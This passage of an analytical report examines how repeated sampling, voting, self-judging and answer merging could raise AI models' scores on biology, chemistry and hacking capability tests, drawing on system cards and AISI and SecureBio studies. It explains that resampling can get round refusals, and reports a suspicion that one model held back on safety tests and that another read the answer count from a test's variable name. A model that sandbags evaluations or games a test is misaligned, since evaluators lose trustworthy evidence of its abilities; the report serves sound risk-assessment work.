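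A user whose provider hides token probabilities can score the answers with another model's probabilities instead. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples*, used Llama-3.1-8B to choose among five answers from OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o. Their score is higher for answers that Llama rates as probable given a few worked examples, and lower for answers that seem to copy those examples. Choosing by this score raised GPT-4o's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, from 47.3% for a random sample to 51.8%. The method is not strictly scorer-free, because it uses a second model and some worked examples, but the second model is free to download and needs no further training.

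When Llama-3.1-8B chose among its own answers to the same questions, its score rose from 23.7% to 33.5%. Selecting answers by self-certainty gave 30.8%, and universal self-consistency gave 28.1%. The starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of the improvement may have come from avoiding samples with no usable answer.

### Asking the model to choose

In universal self-consistency, the model reads all the samples and picks the one most consistent with the rest. This extends voting to answers that agree in substance but not in wording. It has the same main weakness as voting, since the most consistent sample may contain a mistake that many samples share.

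The model must also be able to compare many long texts at once. In the table above, universal self-consistency got worse on CRUXEval between 8 and 64 samples, and Kang and colleagues left out some results because too many prompts exceeded the model's context window. On code generation, universal self-consistency did worse than greedy decoding for Llama-3.1-8B but better for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

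In self-judging, the model tries to identify which of its samples is correct instead of looking for agreement among them. In the simplest version, it scores each sample separately, for example from 1 to 10. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *V1* that models often gave top marks to nearly every sample. On one programming problem, a small Qwen model gave 12 of its 16 solutions 10 out of 10, though only four were correct, and the solution it picked was too slow to pass.

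Singh and colleagues had the model compare two solutions at a time instead. Comparing every pair among 16 solutions would take 120 calls, so their method works like a Swiss-system chess tournament:

1. The model compares random pairs first, then pairs with similar results so far, until every solution has had a minimum number of opponents.
2. It rates both solutions in each pair from 1 to 10, and a clear win counts for more than a narrow one.
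3. The method ranks the solutions by their results so far and pairs neighbours in the ranking.
4. It repeats the last step until it has used its budget of 16 to 48 comparisons, then returns the top solution.

With 16 solutions per problem, pairwise comparison raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on a set of programming contests to 73.3%, from 66.1% when solutions were scored separately. On the hard problems of another programming test, it raised accuracy from 40.2% for a single sample to 63.9%. In one case, a small Qwen model found the only correct solution among 16, which voting could not have done. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a knockout tournament, which needs only 15 matches for 16 solutions, and decides each match by a vote among several judging prompts. However, a correct solution that loses one match is eliminated, whereas in a Swiss system it can recover.

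Perhaps the most relevant test for free-form answers used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight fixes for each bug, then judged them without running any code or seeing the rest of the program. The first fix was correct for 26.3% of the bugs. Choosing the fix with the highest score when each was scored separately raised this to 28.3%, and choosing the winner of pairwise comparisons raised it to 33.3%. Someone choosing between laboratory protocols without a laboratory would be in a similar position, although software and biology may differ in how easily a model can spot a mistake by reading.

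Comparing more than two samples at once can take even less compute. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) split 128 samples into random groups of four, had the model score the samples in each group together, and repeated this with new groups. This beat the better of two earlier methods by 2 to 7 points on mathematics and puzzles, while the best scores on code were about equal. Groups of eight gave more biased rankings on code, possibly because the model had too much to compare.

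The cost is small for an ordinary user. At the prices in the study, GPT-OSS-20B costs $0.03 per million tokens read and $0.10 per million written. Writing 128 answers of 5,000 tokens would cost about six cents, and reading each of them three times would cost about the same. Any tokens the model writes while judging would add to the total.

Like voting, extra judging helps only up to a point, and for much the same reason. Repeating a comparison corrects occasional mistakes, but if the model usually prefers the wrong answer, repetition makes the wrong choice more likely.

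Buvanesh and colleagues split ranking errors into bias and variance. They define p as the chance that the whole judging procedure ranks a particular wrong answer at least as high as a particular right one. This chance is the sum of p², the squared bias, and p(1−p), the variance. More judging pushed p towards 0 or 1, so the variance fell, but the bias levelled off. They estimate that bias would eventually account for 91% to 99% of ranking errors. Across two models and three tests, the accuracy of the chosen answers averaged 14.3 points below pass@128, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 128 samples. The accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, levelled off about 9 points below pass@8 on a set of command-line tasks.

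### Merging samples into a new answer

In answer aggregation, a model reads several of its own samples and tries to write a better solution. The method needs only text, so it works even when the provider hides the model's probabilities and full reasoning. The prompt can be very simple. For GPQA questions, *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) asks the model to analyse whether the responses are consistent and correct, then give a correct solution with clear reasoning.

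Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) merge samples repeatedly in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*. They draw 16 samples, form 16 random sets of four, and have the model write one new solution from each set. They repeat this process on the new solutions, for ten rounds in all, and return one of the last 16 at random. The table gives their percentage scores for the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct. HMMT is a 30-problem mathematics contest like AIME, and SuperGPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge. Voting and choosing by self-check used about as many samples as ten rounds of merging.

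| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Programming | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 41.9 |
| Choosing by self-check | 48.2 | 32.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 |
| Revising one answer repeatedly | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| Majority voting | 68.3 | 35.0 | not applicable | 48.2 |
| One merge of four samples | 56.5 | 36.2 | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| Ten rounds of merging | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 47.4 |

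Ten rounds of merging scored highest on mathematics and programming. Plain voting is far simpler and scored slightly higher on SuperGPQA, the benchmark most like the multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge. Merging also raised the score of a stronger commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash, from 37.8% to 59.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, although the model had access only to summaries of its earlier reasoning.

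A merged answer can be right even when every sample was wrong, whereas choosing among the samples cannot produce a right answer in that case. *The Majority is not always right* (2025), which trains a model to merge solutions, distinguishes selecting a correct sample from synthesising a correct solution that none of the samples contained. For example, the model might combine the first half of one flawed solution with the second half of another. But the merging call also gives the model another chance to solve the problem. If each independent attempt succeeds 30% of the time, four attempts all fail 24% of the time, and a fifth still has a 30% chance of success.

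Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, tested how much of the success comes from that extra chance to solve the problem. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model generated sets of four samples on 60 competition problems. For each set, the model either read the samples and wrote a new answer or tried the problem again without seeing them.

| Correct samples among the four | Aggregation (%) | Fresh attempt (%) | Majority voting (%) |
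|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 27.7 | 0 |
| One | 67.2 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Two or more | 88.7 | 59.7 | 96.0 |

When all four samples were wrong, reading them made the model less likely to find the right answer. On the AIME problems, 84.5% of its wrong answers after reading repeated one of the four, while a fresh attempt matched one of them 37.1% of the time. The model also wrote about 1,700 tokens on average after reading wrong samples, compared with 8,300 for a fresh attempt, so it may have reasoned less for itself. But it lost accuracy even when the four samples came from unrelated problems, so copying wrong answers cannot fully explain the drop.

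The model could combine partial solutions when the task required it. In an artificial test, the answer was the sum of two numbers, and each number appeared in a different wrong sample. Aggregating the samples gave the right answer 76.7% of the time, while a fresh attempt never did. How often this happens on real problems remains unclear.

Aggregation seems most useful when only one of four samples is right, since voting usually misses the correct answer. Its advantage over a fresh attempt was large in that case but not statistically significant, and a user cannot know how many samples are right. All the results come from one small model that read shortened samples, so stronger models may make better use of the samples they read.

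Repeated merging can also lose correct answers. Singh and colleagues found that the share of programming problems with at least one correct solution in the pool fell with every round. When Buvanesh and colleagues enlarged the pool from 8 to 128 solutions, using about 16 times the compute, the final score on a programming test dropped by 6 points. On one problem, 5.8% of the first solutions relied on an unavailable tool, and the model copied the mistake in later rounds until 40% of the solutions contained it. When the model judged the pool after each round and kept only the better half, the mistake almost disappeared and larger pools raised the score again.

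### Are models better at checking than at answering?

Many of these methods rest on the idea that recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one. Venkatraman and colleagues state this as a general property of language models. *General Purpose Verification*, however, cites 2023 work by Huang and colleagues that questioned whether a model can usefully evaluate and improve its own answers, and it reports the same problem in its early trials.

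The method had the model check the steps of its 40 samples for relevance and consistency, rather than revise them, and kept the sample that scored best. This reached 45.9% on GSM8K, compared with 40.5% for the lowest-perplexity sample, although an ordinary program helped check the arithmetic.

Later results for revision are better. In the table from Venkatraman and colleagues, repeatedly revising one answer added 9 points on AIME and 12 on HMMT, but under 2 on SuperGPQA. One plausible reason is that a model can catch a mistake by reworking a calculation, but can't learn a missing fact by rereading its answer. Choosing by self-check added 4 to 6 points on all three tests.

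Singh and colleagues blame much of the earlier failure on having models judge answers in isolation. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) similarly argues that finding the wrong one of two conflicting solutions is easier than deciding whether a single solution is wrong, so its system merges pairs of solutions to an International Physics Olympiad problem. Taubenfeld and colleagues also take their results as evidence that models can judge their own answers, though the ability is modest. Their best signal ranked the right answer higher in 62.3% of pairs.

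Part of the disagreement comes from judging a model's checking by its overall accuracy, when a model with mediocre accuracy can still gain from checking its samples. In the example at the start of this section, the model's verdicts are correct 72% of the time. A judge that rejected every sample would be correct 80% of the time, because 80% of the samples are wrong, but it would be useless for choosing an answer. The model's verdicts double the user's chance of a right answer because it accepts right answers much more often than wrong ones.

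Models can often pick out a better answer from their own samples, especially when they compare samples directly, but some of their mistakes persist however often they check. Outside information still helps. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly and found that telling them whether each one was correct helped most on expert-knowledge questions and software repairs. In a preliminary experiment, Buvanesh and colleagues found that having other models judge the answers of the small model Qwen3.5-4B could reduce the bias that remained after extra self-judging.

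## How much have these methods added on biological and chemical tests?

Most of the gains described so far come from tests of mathematics, programming and general science. Some of the most direct evidence on dangerous knowledge is in system cards, the reports in which AI developers describe a new model's safety tests, but there is little of it. OpenAI has compared models with and without parallel test-time compute, a product setting that runs several lines of reasoning at once and returns one answer, but only on a few biology tests. There is even less evidence on chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the company prioritises biology tests because biological threats could be more severe, and that it uses the results as indicators for both fields.

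### Votes by models and votes by experts

In 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 69% on multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people in a field rarely write down. The score came from the consensus, or majority vote, of ten answers to each question. That score alone does not show how much voting added, because a model could reach 69% from a single-sample accuracy of either 60% or 70%.

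OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's current tacit-knowledge test, which has 60 four-option questions that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. OpenAI compares models with a reference score of 80%, which itself comes from a vote in which the experts' most common answer to each question counted as the group's answer.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, so the experts' vote beat about four in five individual experts by at least 17 points. Different experts know different things, so many of their mistakes cancel out in a vote. A model would probably gain less from a vote among its own samples, because they all share the same gaps in knowledge.

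The usual comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage if the reference score comes from a vote among experts and the model answers only once. A malicious user could remove that disadvantage by drawing more samples. Using GPT-4o's ten-answer consensus made the comparison more even than a single answer would have.

### Why some Pro versions have no scores of their own

OpenAI sells its parallel setting as "Pro". When it released o3-pro in 2025, it published no separate safety results, explaining that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 and that the o3 system card therefore contained the safety details. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected that a *system* card is supposed to cover more than the model. He argued that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results or had other launches to prepare, it should have said so. Another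 commentator wanted the charts to include o3-pro's results, since they presumably differed from o3's.

A few months later, OpenAI described the safety results for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, as "strong proxies" for gpt-5-thinking-pro, and did not repeat those tests on the Pro version. It did run its biology tests on Pro, explaining that parallel compute can raise some scores and that gpt-5-thinking was close to the company's "High" capability threshold, where a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm.

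The improvement on those tests does not seem to have been large. OpenAI writes that the older o3 still had the highest score on the tacit-knowledge test and that no tested model beat the experts' 80%. It also says gpt-5-thinking did best on TroubleshootingBench, a short-answer test on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. If these statements cover the Pro version, parallel compute added nothing on TroubleshootingBench and too little on the tacit-knowledge test to overtake o3.

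The dispute returned in March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro alongside a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Two researchers complained that OpenAI had released what was probably one of the world's best models for biology research without public safety results. They had earlier spent $6,000 running LAB-Bench on GPT-5.2 Pro by accident, when they meant to test GPT-5.2 Thinking. Without tools, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 78.3% on questions about scientific figures, about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did with tools. They called the improvement large, but a comparison with another company's model cannot show how much of it came from the parallel setting.

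The researchers later corrected parts of their criticism. They had thought they were the first to raise the problem, but acknowledged the earlier dispute after a reader quoted OpenAI's statement on o3-pro. They also accepted that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra software around it rather than a separate model. They still recommended that outside teams test such systems soon after release, because OpenAI had tested the Pro version of GPT-5 on biology and outsiders could not tell whether GPT-5.4 Pro needed the same testing.

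One reader suggested a fuller version of OpenAI's reasoning. If the underlying model is safe to release even when malicious users build their own software around it, OpenAI's software should not make it unsafe. A user can already imitate Pro fairly well by sending the same question to the ordinary model many times and asking a model to pick the best response.

This argument depends on how OpenAI tests the ordinary model. If the tests include repeated sampling, a separate Pro score may add little. If they record only single answers, the argument works against OpenAI, because a user who can imitate Pro can also beat the score that OpenAI used for its decision. In that case, a Pro score is also useful evidence about the ordinary model.

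### What the parallel setting added to GPT-5.5

In April 2026, OpenAI still generally treated the ordinary model's safety results as a stand-in for Pro's, but said it would test Pro separately where the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. OpenAI published the following biology scores for GPT-5.5.

| Test | Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry knowledge | reward@4 | 32.3% | 39.3% |
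| Designing DNA that binds to certain proteins | pass@1 | 13.8% | 16.5% |
| Identifying proteins that bind to a target | pass@4 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Tacit knowledge | Accuracy | Below 80%, excluding refusals | 81.7% |

The largest measured gain from the parallel setting was about 7 points, on a biochemistry test. That is about five times the 1.4 points gained by moving from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5. The test includes predicting the structures of chemicals and proteins, the effects of mutations and the products of chemical reactions, so it is the closest result here to a chemistry score. OpenAI considers these abilities correlated with biological risk but not direct contributors to it.

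The name "reward@4" suggests four attempts per question. If only the best of the four counts, as in pass@4, both versions' scores relied on an answer key to pick the best attempt, and the 7-point gain came on top of that. Someone who sees only one answer could gain more or less than 7 points.

Before the test, OpenAI had decided that a 30% jump between models would call for further investigation. It counts this in percentage points, and Pro scored 8.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking. If OpenAI counted relative increases instead, Pro would be just below the threshold at about 27%, and the ordinary GPT-5.5 would be far below it at 4%.

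The other results are less informative. The DNA test has 550 tasks, so the scores correspond to about 76 successes for GPT-5.5 and 91 for Pro, a difference that could be due to chance. Both scores are far below the 80% that OpenAI had set as its level of concern. On the protein test, GPT-5.5 solved about two of 492 problems and Pro solved none.

Those protein scores are strangely low. Each problem offers five candidates, and exactly one binds to the target, so a random pick would be right 20% of the time. OpenAI does not tell the model how many bind, which may lead it to name several or none. If it makes the same mistake in every line of reasoning, combining the lines will not help. OpenAI has since retired the test, partly because some versions of a later model worked out the number of binders from a variable name in the test software.

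On tacit knowledge, Pro's 81.7% is 49 correct answers out of 60, one more than the 48 needed to match the experts' vote. With so few questions, the score is statistically uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. Crossing the reference score also changed nothing in practice, because OpenAI was already applying the safeguards for its High threshold to GPT-5.5.

These figures are an imperfect guide to scorer-free methods. OpenAI says Pro uses parallel test-time compute but does not explain how it arrives at the final answer. Pro might use a trained scorer, which an ordinary user would not have. But a determined user could draw more samples than a commercial product does.

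It is also hard to separate the benefit of several lines of reasoning from the benefit of longer reasoning. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) gives some idea of the difference. It tested GPT-5.5 on questions about office documents at four depths of ordinary reasoning and two levels of Pro. The deepest ordinary setting used roughly twice as much compute as the lightest but scored less than 1 point higher. The two Pro settings scored 61.6% and 63.1%, about 2 and 3 points above the deepest ordinary setting. The higher Pro setting took nearly seven times as long to respond as the lightest ordinary one. Questions about office documents are very different from virology questions, but the result suggests that running a model at its greatest reasoning depth misses some of what the parallel setting can add.

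This matters for how developers describe their results. In the system card *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI says it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". Later, it describes its evaluations as a lower bound, because other prompts, further training or different software could bring out more capability. The lower-bound description is safer for anyone trying to rule out a dangerous ability.

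### Why ten runs are not a vote

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risk, ran its question sets ten times on GPT-5. OpenAI published the average scores across the ten runs, with standard deviations, rather than the scores from a ten-sample vote. On the Virology Capabilities Test, gpt-5-thinking scored 41.4% (standard deviation 1.7 points) and o3 scored 42.0% (standard deviation 0.9 points).

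In each run, the model answers every question once, and SecureBio marks the answers. Averaging the ten totals gives a good estimate of single-sample accuracy. The standard deviation measures how much the total varies between runs. Neither number depends on whether the wrong answers agree with one another, but the result of a vote does.

Suppose two models each have a 40% chance of answering any one of 322 questions correctly. The first model spreads its mistakes over many wrong answers, none of which appears in more than 20% of samples. The second gives the same wrong answer every time it misses a given question. With one answer per question, both models would average 40%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With enough votes per question, the first model's score would approach 100% and the second's would approach zero.

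The standard deviation does contain a clue about how consistent a model is. If p is the model's chance of answering a particular question correctly, and the samples are independent, then

standard deviation of a run's score = √(sum of p(1−p) over all questions) / number of questions

The term p(1−p) is largest when p is one half and is zero when the model is always right or always wrong. On OpenAI's current version of the virology test, which has 322 questions, a model with a 41% chance of answering each question correctly would have a score that varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. The standard deviation would be zero if the model gave the same answers on every run.

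The standard deviation of 0.9 for o3 is well below 2.7, which suggests that o3 was nearly always right on some questions and nearly always wrong on others. Voting adds little in either case. The evidence is weaker for gpt-5-thinking. Its reported standard deviation of 1.7 comes from only ten runs, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.1, a range that includes 2.7.

SecureBio has continued to repeat its tests, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) uses at least ten runs for accuracy scores on World-Class Bio, an open-response test of knowledge that only a few specialists have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about 9 points more than GPT-5.5. Repeated runs make such comparisons more reliable because one lucky run cannot decide the result.

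An evaluator who has kept all ten answers to each question can also calculate a voting score without drawing more samples. On open-response tests, the evaluator first has to group answers that mean the same thing.

### Tests that do not ask for a single letter

Several biology tests have formats that affect how a user would combine samples. Each question in the virology test lists four to ten statements, and the model must select all the true ones and none of the false ones. OpenAI gives no credit for a partly correct selection. A user could choose the most common selection across samples or take a separate vote on each statement. Voting on each statement can produce a selection that none of the samples contained.

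With this format, voting can raise scores greatly or lower them considerably. If a model judges each of a question's five statements correctly 85% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole question right in only 44% of samples, because all five judgements have to be correct. Taking nine samples and voting on each statement separately raises that to 97%.

Now suppose the model always judges four of the statements correctly but gets the fifth right only 44% of the time. One sample is again right 44% of the time, but a nine-sample vote is right only 36% of the time, and adding more samples would lower that further. Real questions presumably fall somewhere between these cases. An evaluator can find out where by checking which statements the model gets wrong in each sample.

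OpenAI also rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench's protocol section as short-answer questions, to make them harder and more realistic. Universal self-consistency or answer aggregation would suit these questions better than plain voting, as with other free-form answers.

Other tests require numerical answers. In one of OpenAI's newer tests, the model is given laboratory measurements for about half of a set of mutations in a well-studied human protein and predicts the measurements for the rest. OpenAI uses the test to help judge whether a model could assist experts in developing new biological threats. The score is an average R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the mean. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40, compared with a reference score of 0.60.

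For numerical predictions, the obvious scorer-free method is to average the samples. The expected squared error of an average of n independent predictions is

B + V/n

where B is the error that remains in the model's average prediction and V is the error from random differences between samples. Averaging reduces the second part and leaves the first unchanged. It therefore cannot make the expected squared error worse, whereas a majority vote can lower accuracy.

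An R² of 0.40 means the error is 0.60 on a scale where always guessing the mean gives 1. To reach an R² of 0.60, Astra would have to reduce that error to 0.40. Averaging a very large number of predictions would achieve this only if at least a third of the original error came from random differences between attempts. With ten predictions, the share would have to be at least 37%. OpenAI could measure this share by running the test several times and comparing the predictions for each mutation.

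### How these gains compare with the effect of refusals

A model may refuse to answer a biology question even if it knows the answer. To avoid underestimating models, OpenAI also reports what the score would be if every refusal counted as correct. For GPT-6 Astra, this adjustment raised some scores by more than parallel compute changed any of the GPT-5.5 scores above.

| Test | Reference score | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
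|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Protocol questions, short answer | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Repeated sampling can get around some refusals, because a user can recognise a refusal without an answer key and ask again. If the model refuses a question in half of its samples, the chance that it refuses five times in a row is about 3%. Asking again does not help if the model always refuses the question.

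OpenAI's adjustment counts every refused question as correct, so it covers this kind of resampling. It does not cover what a vote could add on questions that the model answers wrongly some of the time. SecureBio instead excludes refused questions, and by that method an early version of Astra scored 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test. An evaluator who adds a voting gain to a published score therefore has to know how refusals were counted.

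Consistent underperformance would be a more serious problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi notes that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the tests for OpenAI's High threshold in biology. He suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back, although the scores alone are not enough to establish this. If a model holds back in most of its samples, a vote will return the weaker answer more often than a single sample would.

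For GPT-6 Astra, three of the four adjusted scores were already above their reference scores, and OpenAI applied its High safeguards. An extra gain from sampling would not have changed that decision. The Next Web (2026) reported at the time of the release that paying customers would also get a Pro version.

The short-answer protocol test is the only test in the table where sampling could change the result. After the adjustment for refusals, Astra had the equivalent of 49 correct answers out of 108 and needed 59 to pass the reference score. A gain as large as GPT-5.5 Pro's in biochemistry would add seven or eight, leaving Astra two or three short.

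## Do the gains carry over to long tasks with tools, such as hacking exercises?

In a hacking exercise, unlike in most biology and chemistry tests, the model works as an agent. It runs a command, reads the output and decides what to do next, sometimes for hundreds of steps. A complete attempt, called a run, may end in a working program, a repaired file or access to a machine. Two successful runs may share hardly any lines, so there are no identical answers to count. McFadyen and colleagues gave this as one reason for using pass@k instead of voting in their AISI study of long tasks.

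Voting is still possible when a task ends in a short answer. For example, *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) describes majority voting among search agents. A user could also take a majority vote in a capture-the-flag exercise, where the agent has to recover a secret string. But an attacker can see whether they got in, so one success in 20 runs is enough and they have no reason to take a vote.

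This makes pass@k a realistic measure for such tasks, and OpenAI already reports pass@12 on its own capture-the-flag exercises. If each run at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds in 5% of its runs on a single task has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 runs. This calculation doesn't work with an average over a whole test, because a model could average 5% by always solving one task in 20 and never solving the rest. More runs would then not raise its score.

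Exercises also leave out some consequences of failure. On a real network, a failed attempt may crash the target or alert its defenders. An attacker may therefore get fewer tries than the evaluator allows, unless they can practise on a copy of the system first.

### What AISI tested

The main part of the AISI study ran the same five tests on three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). For two hacking tests, McFadyen and colleagues reused data that AISI had collected from an overlapping set of models. Both companies have since released stronger models.

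| Test | Content | Tasks | Models | Token limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Jobs at a computer's command line | 86 | 6 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | 6 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 6 | 10 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 100 | 6 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 100 | 6 | 5 million |
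| Capture-the-flag | Separate hacking exercises | 71 | 10 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | One simulated attack on a company network | 1 | 5 | 100 million |

These limits are roughly ten to a thousand times higher than usual. To let a run continue that long, the software had the model summarise its earlier work whenever the text exceeded 130,000 tokens.

On the first five tests, a model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. After each submission, the software prompted it to refine the answer or try a different approach. Each model made five runs per task without feedback, in which the software reported only that the answer had been saved. It made another five with feedback, in which the software reported whether the answer was correct and ended the run at the first correct one. On HealthBench, the feedback was a number of points. A second model ended the run if the first kept submitting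 the same answer.

The table shows how many percentage points resubmission added to the first submission's score, averaged over the six models. HealthBench normally awards partial credit, so for this comparison the researchers split its answers into successes and failures at the median score.

| Test | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
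| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

The benefit of feedback was statistically significant only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, the first submission was right about 24% of the time in both conditions. Resubmitting raised this to about 33% without feedback and 50% with it.

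Feedback seems to have helped by keeping the models searching. Without it, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model was repeating itself. Successful runs took slightly more submissions with feedback than without it, so the models were not simply finding the same answers sooner.

A malicious user with a similar biology question would have no answer key to provide this feedback, so the 25.2 points overstate what they could gain.

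### Why the no-feedback gain still needs an answer key

Even the 9.3-point gain depends on a scorer, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, whether or not the model knew which one. Suppose a model submits A, then B, then A again, then C, and the correct answer is B. McFadyen and colleagues would count this as a success, but a user without a scorer would get C by keeping the last answer or A by taking the most common one.

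When the researchers scored only the first or last submission, results fell on most tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. SWE-Bench Pro was the exception, because models that reached a correct repair kept it. This exception must refer to the last submission, since the first scored 12.7 points lower. A user who kept the model's final repair would therefore have received about the whole gain without feedback or a scorer.

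On the other tests, the user would have to choose among the submissions. In a small pilot mentioned in a footnote to the study, a model picked the best of several submissions, which recovered much of the gap on some tests. That fits the earlier results on self-judging, but the pilot is too small to show how much of the 9.3 points an ordinary user could get.

Other work on agents is less encouraging. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 496 long tasks in web search, coding, reasoning and the use of online tools. Going from one run to four raised pass@k by about half on average. Three ways of choosing a result, including pairwise comparison and majority voting, all scored lower than pass@k and sometimes did worse as the number of runs grew. Scores were generally lower when GPT-5 judged the runs than when each model judged its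 own.

For the third, "self-choice", Li and colleagues counted only how often a model recognised its correct runs, so a model that approved everything would score 100%. Pairwise comparison is better evidence because it selects one run, which the researchers can mark.

Finished runs can also be hard to tell apart. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined the scores that a small OpenAI model gave to 180 runs on 36 command-line tasks that each had both successes and failures. The median gap in scores was 0.049, and the gap was below 0.02 for 14 tasks. A long run may contain thousands of lines of commands and output, and a mistake in just one of them may have ruined it.

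### One long run or ten short ones

A user with a fixed budget can buy one long run or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by dividing each test's token limit among ten runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, they compared one run of 5 million tokens with ten of 500,000.

| Test | One long run (%) | Ten short runs (%) | Total tokens at which ten runs overtake one |
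|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1 | 78.4 | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 65.7 | 72.0 | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 | 23 to 30 million |

These figures combine runs with and without feedback, and a task counts as solved if any submission in any run was correct. The gains are largest on the two question-answering tests, where a user has no automatic way to find the right answer among ten. A model graded both of those tests, and its errors can accumulate over repeated attempts. On the three tests that a program marks, splitting the budget added only 3 to 6 points. The comparison did not include the hacking tests.

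On all five tests, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into shorter runs. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one, as did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. The trend is tentative because it rests on six models, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. But newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on hacking, mathematics and command-line tasks, which is consistent with the trend.

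Short runs may stop too early to finish a long task. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. The agent needs millions of tokens for each hour of human work. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten runs of 10 million tokens would therefore probably all have failed, while three runs of 33 million could each have succeeded.

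The shorter hacking exercises show the effect too. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. All ten models in the later study were still improving at 50 million. AISI also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the best models could complete with 80% reliability. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. An evaluator who uses many short runs could miss these abilities completely.

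Longer runs eventually lose their advantage, though. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on problems with no perfect solution, such as packing shapes or speeding up a program. They compared the agents' progress with that from making independent attempts and keeping the best. If one person makes n attempts and another makes m, the best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any of them. The first person therefore wins with probability n/(n + m), so ten attempts beat one about 91% of the time.

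The agents improved faster than this benchmark at first but more slowly later, when starting afresh would have been a better use of tokens. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens across three runs worked better than using them all in one long run or splitting them across ten short ones. The ratings imply that the three runs would beat the single run in about 82% of comparisons and the ten runs in about 89%. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that an agent commits to an approach early and finds it harder to abandon as work accumulates, while a fresh run may begin with a better idea.

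Their results and AISI's are compatible. Splitting a token budget across several runs helps once each run has enough tokens to make real progress, and a network attack requires far more tokens for that than a medical question does. Newer models may also raise the number of tokens each run needs before splitting helps.

### When agents work in teams

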